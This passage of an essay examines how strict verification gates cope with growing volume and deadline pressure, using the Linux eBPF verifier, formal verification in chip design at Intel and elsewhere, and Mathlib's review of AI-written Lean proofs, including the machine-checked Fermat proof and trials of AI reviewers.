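When the verifier detected a problem, it reset the range to "any number" and continued. It could then reject a good program because of code that would never run. In one case, valid networking programs from Cilium failed to load after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster of machines lost its connections.

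Vishwanathan and colleagues use the contradiction to identify paths the verifier can skip. If no number fits all five descriptions, the path is impossible. Trying every number would take far too long, so they wrote a function that jumps straight to the next number that fits the known bits. For example, if the range is 5 to 11 and the known bits allow only 4 and 12, then 5 doesn't fit the bits and the next number that does is 12. That is outside the range, so no number fits both.

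The full check adds 1.48% to the verifier's running time on average, and the jumping function, which has a machine-checked proof, is now part of Linux. With this change, the verifier accepts more safe programs without loosening its requirements. An earlier project had already proved that the verifier's arithmetic and branching rules were sound. Its proof missed the problem because its specification covered only paths that can actually happen, and the problem lay outside them.

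Other flaws have let unsafe programs through. Linux and its main distributions have moved away from letting ordinary users load eBPF programs, partly because of these flaws and partly because software checks can't fully prevent attacks on flaws in processors. As with Godot's new rules for contributors, fewer people are allowed to submit, but the change also means the verifier has less to achieve. Jia and colleagues say that it now guards against mistakes by trusted administrators and no longer against attackers. However, a 2026 conference proposal by Martin Fink of the Technical University of Munich still describes the verifier as the security boundary for untrusted programs.

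### Programs that carry proofs

The verifier could reason more precisely with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. But a solver can have more than 500,000 lines of code, which is too much to put inside the kernel. Hao Sun and Zhendong Su's *Prove It to the Kernel*, which won a best paper award at the operating systems conference SOSP in 2025, describes BCF, a system that leaves the search to a solver outside the kernel and has the kernel check only the resulting proof.

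Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a message proposing BCF to Linux's developers, sets out the steps. The verifier analyses a program as usual until it reaches a check that it can't complete. It then goes back over the instructions that led there and writes down exactly how the program computed each number. From this it builds a condition that would be true only if something could go wrong. For the program with 800 bytes of space, the condition is

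0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800.

The kernel pauses and sends the condition to the solver, which looks for a proof that no value of u satisfies it. The kernel checks each step of this proof and continues with the program if they are all valid, so it doesn't need to trust the solver.

With BCF, Linux could accept 403 (79%) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Sun later explained that he had started with 1,588 program files and removed those that the verifier analysed in the same way, which left 512. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in under three seconds. That is slow for the verifier, but a developer waits for this check only when the program would otherwise be rejected.

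The safety requirement doesn't change, so this should only improve checking, provided the proof checker is correct. Nobody had verified the checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while formally describing how it works. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, some steps went unchecked, and some mistakes involved the checker's own use of memory. The researchers showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted, so an addition meant only to reduce false rejections had weakened the gate without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

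They described their replacement checker, Keel, in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if the condition really is impossible. They then proved that the C version follows that description, uses memory correctly and takes time at most proportional to the size of its input. The time bound matters because an attacker could otherwise tie up the kernel with a huge proof. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that the old one had refused, and it rejected the forgeries. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall.

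Keel still relies on unverified parts, including the C compiler and the verifier code that generates the condition. If that code generated the wrong condition, even a valid proof of it would be useless.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes moving more of the search out of the kernel. A tool outside the kernel supplies a certificate covering the whole program, including facts that hold on every iteration of each loop. The kernel only checks that these facts hold at the start, remain true after each iteration and make every memory access safe, so it never has to step through the loop. The team's prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far, but early tests suggest that the method works particularly well on large ones, where the current verifier has the most paths to explore.

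### Replacing the verifier with Rust

Jia and colleagues think better proofs won't solve the underlying problem: programmers have to satisfy both a compiler and a separate verifier with different requirements. Their system, Rex, drops the verifier. Programmers write kernel programs in a restricted form of Rust that bans `unsafe`, and a trusted compiler checks them. A layer of trusted code lets the programs call the kernel safely.

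The compiler can't guarantee that a program finishes, so Rex uses a timer to stop programs that run too long. It also records the locks and other resources each program holds so that it can release them if the program fails. If a program has no recursion or indirect calls, Rex calculates its stack use in advance. Otherwise, it checks before each call that enough stack space remains. In tests, Jia and colleagues found that Rex programs performed as well as eBPF ones, and their version of BMC was simpler than the original.

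Rex is, however, less strict than the eBPF verifier in one respect, because it admits some programs that won't end and stops them later. The verifier admits a program only after establishing that it will end. The kernel survives either way, but a network filter that stops while in use may be a serious problem for the people who depend on it. When a Rex program fails, Rex also removes any others that share its data, because the data may be inconsistent.

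The other drawback is that everyone has to trust the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier. Jia and colleagues accept this because they assume that an administrator, rather than an attacker, loads the program. They expect Rex to coexist with eBPF and be most useful for large programs. *Rex and its integration with Rust-for-Linux* (Jia and Qin, December 2025) proposed connecting Rex with Linux's existing support for Rust.

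### Why neither check became optional

Like static analysers, the borrow checker and the eBPF verifier test properties that nearly every program needs, so reviewers don't need to check a new specification for each program. The rules do change, especially for eBPF, where each new kernel function needs its own rules. But the work of updating them grows with the number of features and hardly at all with the number of programs submitted.

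Speed matters for the same reason. A person waits seconds or minutes for a compiler and usually much less for the eBPF verifier, and no reviewer has to approve the result. In the load model, almost all the human attention comes from programmers whose code is rejected. That attention grows with the number of programmers, so programs don't queue for a fixed group of reviewers. AI agents can do much of the programmers' work too, at least where the error messages are as good as Rust's.

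Programmers also have little to gain by avoiding these checks. The usual alternative to an eBPF program is a kernel module, which Linux loads without any comparable safety check and which can crash the machine. The person who loads the module usually runs that machine, so they suffer the crash themselves. In the case Kleppmann describes, by contrast, most of the harm from developers' bugs falls on users. A team that chose Rust for its guarantee would lose that guarantee by going back to C++. If only a few lines are the problem, `unsafe` lets the team exempt those and keep the check everywhere else.

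Perhaps most important, the people under deadline pressure don't control the checkers' settings. Cilium's developers need their programs to load on kernels that other people maintain, so when the verifier refused a safe program, they rewrote it. An engineering manager can waive a company's internal check the day before a release, but can't change the rules of Rust or Linux that quickly. Rasmussen's drift requires people who can move the boundary a little at a time, and few people working under these two checkers can do that.

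Both of these gates succeeded, and gates that people abandoned would be harder to find. Neither case shows what happens when requirements differ from one program to the next, as they normally do in business software. That limit will matter more as AI writes more kernel code. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026), in *shirudo*, expect agents to become the natural authors of eBPF patches that protect running systems from newly found flaws. The verifier could check thousands of such patches a day for memory errors and endless loops, but it would also accept a patch that passes those checks and blocks the wrong traffic.

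## Formal checks in chip design under production deadlines

Unlike Cilium's developers, who can't change the eBPF verifier's rules before a deadline, a chip company sets most of its own rules, and the managers who want a chip on time also decide how much checking it needs. They have strong reasons both to check and to hurry. After tape-out, when a design goes to manufacture, a serious fault usually means a respin, in which the company corrects the design and makes the chips again. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* puts the cost of a set of masks for printing an advanced chip at tens of millions of dollars, and a respin also delays volume production by months.

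### What the Pentium division bug changed

In 1994 Professor Nicely, a number theorist, noticed that his Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. As *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts, Intel considered this "an extremely minor technical problem", but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the processors.

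Users bear most of the harm from bugs in Kleppmann's account, but Intel itself paid for the flaw in the Pentium's floating-point unit. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, writes that Intel's management reacted with "don't ever let this happen again", and that by 1996 the company was proving properties of that unit.

Some flaws are less expensive. Intel expected to repair another one with software upgrades, without replacing any chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997).

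### How Intel verified the Core i7's execution engine

For over a decade, Intel mostly used proofs to supplement ordinary testing. With the Core i7, it made proof the main check on the execution cluster, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*. The cluster carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks each instruction.

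Testing could never cover every case, because a single instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations of data. Simulations of the whole chip ran at two or three cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion for the real processor. Before tape-out, a large server farm simulated the equivalent of only a few minutes of the finished chip's work in total.

Intel's engineers used symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each wire, while a symbolic one can put a variable there and work out a formula for every wire that depends on it. In a circuit that adds two bits, a and b, the formula for the sum wire is "exactly one of a and b is 1" and the formula for the carry wire is "both are 1". One run covers all four cases, and a run with 160 variables covers all 2¹⁶⁰ cases. The tool then compares the resulting formulas with the specification.

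These formulas can outgrow the computer's memory, so the tool may replace some of them with X, meaning "unknown". If the output is still correct, it is correct for any value X could stand for. If the output depends on X, the proof fails, which is a false rejection if the circuit is correct. The engineer then has to keep more detail or split the problem. Choosing automatically where to put X solved most of these difficulties, but engineers had to prove multiplication and division in stages.

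The proofs also relied on assumptions about the signals arriving from the rest of the chip. The team checked every assumption during simulations of the whole processor and found that many needed correction.

The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on it at any time. The team was about the size of a normal testing team for such a component, or perhaps slightly larger. It reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week, so designers quickly learned when a change had broken something.

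Cost was comparable because Intel dropped a large part of the testing. Kaivola and colleagues explain that proofs added to full testing look like a poor investment, since the tests find most of the bugs first and are credited with them. Proving only part of a component also saves little testing. Testers list the interesting situations and run random inputs until nearly all have occurred, relying on those inputs to exercise unlisted situations too. If they stop covering the proved part, they lose some of this accidental coverage. A strict gate may therefore be easier to afford when it completely replaces an older check.

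### The bugs that escaped

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached manufactured chips, the fewest for any cluster in the design. One escaped because the specification did not define how to handle negative infinity. Another came from a faulty protocol between the execution and memory clusters, which the execution cluster followed correctly. The third caused a setting to be lost when two threads changed it at once, and the team had not yet verified that logic at tape-out.

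Simulation of the whole chip caught two more bugs that the formal work had missed. So three of the five misses came from incorrect specifications, two from unfinished verification, and none from a failure of the proof method.

The unfinished proofs are the clearest evidence here of a deadline overriding a check. When Intel taped out, the team had not finished most of its proofs about stored state and some about passing results between instructions. This resembled a waiver granted on a promise to supply the proofs later. The team finished them before the design reached production quality, but one bug got into silicon in the meantime.

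### Competition at Intel since then

Intel kept formal verification as a gate despite launch deadlines. Kama (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, describes comprehensive formal verification of execution engines as standard in virtually all Intel Core projects over the previous two decades. Kaivola and colleagues found the work considerably easier to repeat on later designs, which helped the practice last. After researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways of stealing data through processors, Kama and Kaivola (2021) extended the same methods to look for data leaks and found potential ones that were previously unknown.

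The pressure may have had more effect elsewhere in Intel. The blog post *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* reproduces an anonymous account of a meeting in late 2013, when Intel was losing the market for mobile processors to ARM. The head of validation reportedly told staff that they had to work faster and couldn't live forever in the shadow of the division bug. This is very close to the drift Rasmussen described, but the evidence is weak because the blogger couldn't confirm the story, and one of the anonymous commenters who supported it had left Intel before the meeting. The blogger also heard that formal verification staff left around then, although Apple was attracting many Intel employees with better pay.

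By 2026 competition was instead pushing Intel to get chips right in fewer versions. Its Sapphire Rapids server processor had gone through a dozen versions and contained as many as 500 bugs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan stamps out chip bugs*. Tan now wants the first version of each chip to be ready for production, and he says engineers will be fired if a chip needs more than two major versions.

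This raises the expected penalty for skipping a check, but Tan's rule requires a result without specifying how engineers should achieve it. Tom's Hardware points out that they might do so with less ambitious designs as well as heavier verification.

### Sign-off and waivers at tape-out

Before tape-out, a team checks a chip design against a list of sign-off criteria. EE Times' *When Do You Tapeout?* (2001) lists Motorola's: 40 billion random cycles without a bug, completed tests, coverage goals met, a falling rate of new bugs, and "a certain date on the calendar". A one-gigahertz chip runs 40 billion cycles in 40 seconds. The date provides no evidence about the chip, though it isn't clear whether Motorola let it override the other four criteria.

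Modern criteria still leave room for judgement. At Graphcore, which makes AI chips, tests had to exercise 100% of the lines and expressions in the design's code and switch every signal, according to sign-off slides by Wood (2020). Engineers could waive gaps, and the team reviewed those waivers at each tape-out. Reviewers skipped every checklist item marked "yes" and discussed the rest. Whenever the team nearly missed a problem, it added a check to the list.

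Many waivers don't lower the standard. A line of code that can never run needs no test, and checks on a chip's physical layout report some harmless errors. Electronic Design's *Waived errors in third-party IP* describes tools that automatically waive layout errors that match patterns the manufacturer has specified, record each waiver, and leave borderline cases for analysis.

Teams can also use the same procedure to excuse missing work, so it matters who approves the waivers. A checklist from Open Se Cura, an open-source hardware project, requires a technical steering committee to sign off the waiver files, and it also requires a review of bugs marked "Won't Fix". OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist*, for a component of an open-source security chip, lists two regression-test setups as "Done w/ waivers" because they existed only locally. Outsiders can see these exceptions, but someone still has to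 read each waiver, and five times as many designs would probably produce about five times as many waivers.

The market affects how strict sign-off is. Blackmore's *Pre-silicon Digital Verification Sign-Off for Infineon Automotive Microcontrollers* describes criteria that cover every identified requirement and use methods from a car-safety standard. SemiWiki reports that nobody compromises on quality for medical and automotive chips, which need approval from internal and external auditors, while makers of consumer electronics may drop features to meet a deadline. Dropping an unfinished feature leaves less to check and need not weaken the gate. Godot's restrictions similarly reduce what its reviewers have to check.

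### First-silicon success falls to 5%

Wilson Research Group's survey for Siemens, which sells verification tools, is the longest record of the industry's results. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on chips achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version needed no respin before production.

| Edition | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
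|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 30% historically | 67% |
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

The early figures support the view that strict verification can stay usable as output grows. In 2012 Siemens found that the share of late projects had barely changed in more than five years, although chips had become far more complex. In 2020 Siemens reported that the number of respins had not increased since 2012. Schedules were no worse in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*, but first-silicon success had already begun to fall.

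The size of that fall, from 24% to 14%, is uncertain because it may partly reflect different respondents. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), from Siemens' training site Verification Academy, says the survey recruited participants through industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024. However, Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described that year's sample as drawn from industry lists.

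The 2024 and 2026 editions used the same recruitment method, so the drop from 14% to 5% is harder to dismiss, but 5% of the 320 chip respondents is only about 16 people. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that the sample includes an especially large number of people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

Use of formal tools grew over the same years. In 2022 teams used formal property checking on 35% of designs and automatic formal checks on 32%, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* cites annual growth of about 5.8% and 8.7% respectively, which would have brought the shares to roughly 39% and 38% by 2024. Much of this use is less demanding than Intel's work. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*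 attributes about half of reported use to ready-made checks, which, like static analysers, don't require engineers to write properties.

Formal tools are unlikely to have caused the decline. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using formal and other advanced methods had fewer respins in the 2024 survey. Teams that use such methods may also be better staffed, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

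### Deadlines or complexity

Deadlines alone don't explain the recent fall in first-silicon success, because about two-thirds of projects were already late when the success rate was around 30%. Teams also respond to deadline pressure at least partly by finishing late. If they always dropped checks to meet the schedule, far fewer projects would be late.

There is better evidence that chips have outgrown the checks. The head of Vtool, a verification company, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Done?* that many chips needing respins had met their 100% coverage targets. Those targets didn't test for the faults that made the respins necessary. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that failures increasingly arise where hardware, software, power and security interact. A product can fail even when each block satisfies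 its formal properties, as with the faulty protocol in the Core i7.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Matt Graham of the toolmaker Cadence describes companies that used to make one chip every 18 months and now make four or five a year without a matching increase in staff. A Synopsys executive says in the same article that 70% of respins involve design errors caused by specification changes. Proving that a design met the outdated specification wouldn't have prevented those errors.

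Haste contributes to design errors. Ashish Darbari, whose company Axiomise provides formal verification services, says his team finds mishandled error cases within two or three weeks on project after project, because the designers had run out of time. Semiconductor Engineering's opinion column *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* blames the rush to serve AI, but its author concedes that the survey doesn't identify a cause.

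Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so a low rate of first-silicon success doesn't always mean somebody skipped a required check. A company may loosen the first gate to tape out early, because real chips run tests much faster than simulators, and still apply its strictest standard before production.

Planned respins also weaken the incentive to check before tape-out. Finding the only serious bug left in a design saves a respin, but finding one of ten may save nothing, because the other nine still force the respin. Once complexity has made the first attempt almost certain to fail, a manager facing a deadline has less reason to wait for the last proof. Growing complexity can therefore lead to looser checks even when deadline pressure stays the same.

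### AI in chip verification

Most chip teams now use AI for part of this work. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 survey participants used it beyond trials, mainly to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyse coverage, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification process. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, and these figures measure adoption, not its effect on escaped bugs.

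Faster debugging alone would not keep up with the growth Graham describes. Verification engineers spend 47% of their time debugging, according to Sigasi. If AI eliminated all of it, each chip would still need 53% of the original work, so four times as many chips would need 2.1 times the original total. Many of the extra chips may be variants of earlier ones, which would reduce the work, but AI would probably also have to take over much of the testing and proving.

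Intel's experience suggests that the search for hardware invariants is among the safest parts of proving to hand over to AI. An AI could propose invariants freely, because the tool would reject wrong ones. Kaivola and colleagues considered this search one of the two hardest parts of the job, and the Core i7 proof needed about 800 invariants.

AI-written assertions, the statements of what a circuit should do, carry more risk. Synopsys' chief executive said early customers were using AI to generate both assertions and parts of the design, cutting some tasks from days to minutes. If one model writes both, they can contain the same mistake, as De Millo and colleagues warned. Intel's engineers missed one of their five bugs this way without AI, because the circuit and its specification both reused material from an earlier project and neither included a change the new design required.

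## Mathlib, a proof library receiving AI-written mathematics

Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. It dates from 2017, and many large Lean projects build on its definitions and theorems. Unlike chipmakers, who work toward a manufacturing date, Mathlib has no such deadline and no customers, so it shows how the volume of submissions affects a strict verification gate when there is little time pressure.

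Every contribution to Mathlib has to pass two gates. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, and people then decide whether the work belongs in the library.

### What the kernel leaves to reviewers

*ProofJudge* (2026) describes a contribution that proved a fact about maps between topological spaces. The proof was valid, so the kernel accepted it, but Mathlib already contained the result. The merged version replaced the whole proof with one line citing that result.

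Reviewers also consider whether a result is general enough to reuse. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026), a mathematician at Imperial College London, criticised a 30-line proof about polynomials that a contributor had taken from an AI and shortened. He wanted a general fact proved first: if one function grows much faster than another, the slower one can exceed it only within a bounded region. The result about polynomials would then follow, and others could reuse the general fact.

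The kernel checks even less about definitions. Suppose someone defines a prime as any positive whole number with at most two divisors. This wrongly includes 1, but Lean accepts the definition and every valid proof about these "primes". A person has to notice that the definition doesn't match the usual one.

Mathlib also needs upkeep, because its contributors constantly rename, move and generalise existing results, and somebody has to repair any proof that breaks. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) add that review teaches newcomers how to design a library, a benefit that Godot's maintainers also value. *Growing Mathlib* also describes the kernel as a help to beginners, because they can propose changes without fear of breaking other proofs.

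More computers can check more proofs, but they don't increase the time reviewers have. In the load model, every submission to Mathlib needs human attention, so the reviewers' load falls only if people submit less or each review takes less time.

### The queue and AI's unknown share of it

Mathlib grew from 140,000 lines in 2020 to about 2 million by October 2025, according to *Growing mathlib*, the slides from a talk in Bonn (Rothgang, 2025). It then had about 230,000 theorems, 116,000 definitions and 650 contributors, but only 53 official reviewers. Of those reviewers, 26 were maintainers, who make the final decision on contributions. Many maintainers are academics who do this work alongside teaching and administration.

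Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025. Many weren't waiting for a reviewer, because their authors still had changes to make or they depended on other unfinished work. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, put the review backlog at roughly 300 pull requests and the median wait at about two weeks in its 2026 roadmap. In the same roadmap, the Initiative identified the review queue as the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

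Long waits for review predate the recent surge in AI-written proofs. Ilin (2024), in *mathlib PR etiquette*, asked how to get two contributions reviewed after a week without a response, and another member replied that reviews took weeks or months. By February 2026, Rothgang thought getting reviews had become less of a problem, and that it was harder to clean up nearly finished code and split it into good pull requests.

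Nobody has a reliable figure for AI's share of the submissions. In a policy proposal from September, Rothgang (2025) suggested that authors should disclose their use of AI, because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. The rule was still a draft in January 2026. Another participant warned that penalising AI-assisted work would encourage authors to hide it, so a count of disclosures could be too low. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman found no statistics on how the number of open pull requests had grown over time, only maintainers' reports of more spam.

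The queue also leaves out work that people choose not to submit. In the *sloplib* discussion, the physicist Tobias Osborne said he could produce 2,000 lines of Lean on a good day with one AI subscription. He kept the code in his own collection because he thought it would be "indecent" to ask human reviewers to read it. At that rate, one person would match Mathlib's average yearly growth since 2020 in about 160 good days.

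### A proof five times the size of Mathlib

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, which it depends on.

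By the kernel's standard, this was a success. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Two external checkers accepted the proof, and one also confirmed that the statement matched Mathlib's. As in Miranda's example, people need to read only the statement to know what the agents proved.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would hold even if the agents had defined some advanced object incorrectly, because the theorem's statement doesn't mention that object and the kernel checked every step from the flawed definition to the conclusion. But anyone who reused the definition in another theorem could prove something about the wrong object. Reviewers therefore have good reason to read such definitions, even though mistakes in them wouldn't invalidate the proof.

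Anthropic acknowledges that the proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Mathlib has added about 320,000 lines a year since 2020, so reviewing the proof's 10.5 million lines at that pace would take more than 30 years. Experts could probably shorten the proof a great deal first, but if they cut it to a tenth of its length, the ratio Buzzard had guessed for AI-written proofs, the review would still take about three years.

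The proof's size doesn't measure how much new mathematics AI has discovered. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks the result teaches us nothing about mathematics itself. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, however, he says the proof's many layers show that people can now build on AI-written formal proofs.

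### Tools that save reviewers' time

Mathlib's maintainers have automated much of the routine checking with linters, programs that compare code with written rules. Baanen and colleagues list more than 50 of them. Some enforce formatting, and others find assumptions that a proof never uses. An unused assumption often means the theorem holds more generally than its author thought.

One linter addresses the brittleness that troubled Amazon's engineers. It warns when a proof calls a general simplification routine and then takes a step that works only if the routine produces one exact result. A later improvement to the routine could change that result and break the proof. Another linter, still a prototype in 2025, looks for subtraction of natural numbers. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a statement that uses subtraction can easily mean something its author didn't intend.

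Linters make Mathlib's gate stricter while reducing reviewers' work, because authors fix the problems they flag before a person reads the code. Linters work equally well on AI-written code. However, *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) argues that AI remains noticeably weaker at designing a library than at shortening a proof, because good design depends on how every part will fit together. It adds that saving authors time with AI often creates more work for reviewers.

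Other tools help people find the right work to review. Mathlib labels each contribution by subject and suggests a reviewer with suitable expertise and spare capacity. Rothgang says this stops people from assuming someone else will respond, although volunteers still have to follow up on stalled reviews. In *Starting a triage team*, Rothgang (2025) proposed that volunteers take turns spending about an hour a week on stalled contributions.

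In March 2026, Mathlib's review dashboard had separate pages for reviewers, authors and maintainers with little time. It could sort contributions by their total time in review. GitHub shows only the date of the last activity, so a passing comment can make a neglected contribution look active.

Maintainers also share the work with experienced reviewers, who can recommend a contribution before a maintainer makes the final decision. In Rothgang's count, reviewers had recommended 1,659 of 4,986 merged contributions, about a third. This adds human reviewing capacity without dropping a requirement, but it needs a steady supply of experienced volunteers.

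*Autoformalizing the calculation of π₃(S²)* (2026) describes another way to add capacity. The team used OpenAI's Codex to formalise a result from topology with agda-unimath, a library for a different proof checker. They don't consider such a project finished until it has improved the library, but their AI-written code isn't yet good enough to submit. They plan to extract the useful parts, review them first and then help the library's maintainers with refereeing. If authors did this routinely, reviewing capacity would grow with the number of submissions.

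### Can AI judge what belongs in Mathlib?

Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built botbaki, an AI reviewer that anyone could summon to a Mathlib pull request by February 2026. A user reports one trial in *botbaki* (Morrison, 2026). Botbaki found two real mistakes, a misnamed lemma and a repeated command, and made two bad suggestions. The user still thought it worth developing, and the system uses reviewers' feedback to revise its instructions. One trial can't establish its accuracy, but both mistakes it found were local ones that a reader could find without thinking about the library's design.

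Xie and colleagues tested AI reviewers on a much larger scale. They collected 15,895 versions of contributions from 12,063 Mathlib pull requests, all of which had passed the automatic build. They labelled the 11,409 versions that Mathlib had accepted "merge-ready". The other 4,486 had either needed revision before acceptance or came from pull requests that were never merged.

The AI reviewers had to predict these labels without seeing the human reviewers' comments. They first received the code changes and Mathlib's style guidance. In later rounds, Xie and colleagues added linter results and other diagnostics, then the author's description. Two coding agents, tested on 500 versions of each kind, could also search a copy of the library.

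With all the information, Codex running GPT-5.4 correctly identified 92% of the merge-ready versions but only 12% of the unready ones. Its overall answers imply that it called about 83% of the unready versions ready. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 52%, compared with 50% for a program that approved everything.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recognised only 12% of the unready versions. It gave a usable answer in only 56% of cases, because it often ran out of time or returned its answer in the wrong format. The remaining systems were smaller models that couldn't search the library. When Xie and colleagues gave them an early version and the final, accepted version of the same contribution, the two with enough usable answers ranked the accepted version higher only about half the time.

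These results are a poor basis for letting an AI approve contributions, but the test was hard for reasons unrelated to the models' judgement. A version counts as unready even if a reviewer requested only a small change. Some authors may have abandoned good work, although excluding contributions that never merged barely changed the results. Mathlib's experts didn't take the same test, so nobody knows how well they would have done without the discussion. Stronger models are also available now.

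*ProofJudge* concludes more optimistically that modern models can recognise some of the qualities mathematicians value in a proof, and recommends using them to reduce maintainers' work. For the duplicated topology result, every AI judge searched the library, found the existing version and marked the first submission down each time it ran. Checking for duplication may suit AI especially well, because an agent can point to the earlier theorem and a reviewer can quickly confirm the match.

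Generality and usefulness to later projects are harder to confirm. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), a study of experts' comments on an AI-written formalisation, distinguishes complaints that an automated loop can fix from complaints that need judgement about future reuse. *Lean Census* (2026) measures how AI-written Lean code differs from Mathlib without using a judge. Such statistics can show that one library reuses fewer results than another, but reviewers can't rely on them to decide whether to accept a particular theorem. Even within Mathlib, subject areas differ by a factor of seventeen in how often authors prove a fact inside another proof instead of stating it separately.

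### A library for anything the kernel accepts

In late 2025, Morrison and Johan Commelin, another Mathlib maintainer, proposed a more radical approach, a library called merely-true that would accept AI-written mathematics without human review. According to the rules reproduced by thequantummilkman, the library would automatically merge any contribution that compiled, added no axioms and contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Contributors would need an account linked to an identifiable person or organisation, which would limit spam and vandalism.

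The library would not promise to preserve anything. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, merely-true would delete every file that no longer compiled, and AI agents could then repair and restore them. Floris van Doorn, who works on Mathlib, liked this rule because it would show which AI systems write proofs that survive changes. thequantummilkman feared that large parts of the library would regularly disappear, and preferred to keep the broken theorems with `sorry` in place of their proofs.

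In February 2026, before Morrison and Commelin launched merely-true, Buzzard independently raised a similar idea. He called it "sloplib" and asked people to explain why it would fail. His own project on Fermat's Last Theorem needed many results about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. More generally, AI can't work on a problem in Lean until someone has written the definitions needed to state it. Buzzard estimated that Lean lacked about 1,000 definitions needed to state the major new theorems in mathematics, and thought that dropping Mathlib's standards might get them written in months instead of years.

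Several people argued that knowing a theorem is true would be valuable even if nobody could read its proof. Marcin Pilipczuk, a theoretical computer scientist, described conferences where reviewers have no time to check hastily written 50-page appendices. He imagined that within a decade the conferences would require a Lean proof with each paper. Joseph Tooby-Smith, who runs a physics library in Lean, replied that someone would then have to check that the Lean statement matched the paper. That could require a reviewer who knew both the subject and Lean, and fewer reviewers know both.

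Jireh Loreaux, a mathematician and Mathlib contributor, objected that sloplib would serve only one purpose of formal mathematics. Unreadable proofs don't help people learn, teach or find better abstractions. He also thought it unwise to make progress in mathematics depend on large sums from AI companies. Others worried that people would lose interest in writing a good version of a theorem if they could no longer get credit for formalising it first.

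### Whether such a library would collapse

Some objections concerned the growth of the code. Joseph Myers, a Mathlib contributor, suspected that AI would write proofs ten times too long at every level of a theory. If the excess multiplied at each level, a result with three levels beneath it could need 1,000 times as much code. One participant had seen an AI translate a large program-verification library into Lean. The early stages looked reasonable, but the later stages, which depended on them, contained huge proofs. He planned to rewrite the work himself.

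Alex Kontorovich, who leads another large Lean project, expected other agents to solve this by shortening proofs, cleaning up their structure and putting each theorem in the right file under the right name. He also passed on an argument that mathematics corrects itself. If an AI defines something incorrectly, later theorems that should follow will fail, and the AI will have to revise the definition.

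Later proofs expose some mistakes in definitions. If a definition counts 1 as a prime, the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes is false, because 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. But if an AI writes a definition with a condition that no object can satisfy, every statement about all objects meeting that definition is automatically true, so later proofs become easier instead of failing. To expose that mistake, someone has to ask for an example of an object that meets the definition.

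The Fermat proof weakens the prediction that AI would get stuck on its own definitions. In February, participants doubted that AI could prove much without Mathlib's carefully designed foundations, and one described an attempt with GPT-5.2 that ended in a mess of unjustified assumptions. Six months later, Claude's agents defined advanced concepts and proved tens of thousands of theorems in sequence. They still relied on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two existing projects. The run lasted only 11 days, so it gives little evidence about maintaining such a library for years.

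Definitions may continue to require the most human work. During the discussion, Buzzard shared an expert's advice on how to define a connected reductive group, a basic object in part of number theory. After reading it, he concluded that AI wasn't ready for the task, and he feared that checking its attempts would take more work than writing the definition himself. Minutes later he reported that Claude's attempt had left out the condition that makes the group reductive. People also find definitions hard, and Buzzard's own group had needed three attempts to produce a usable definition of schemes, a central object in algebraic geometry.

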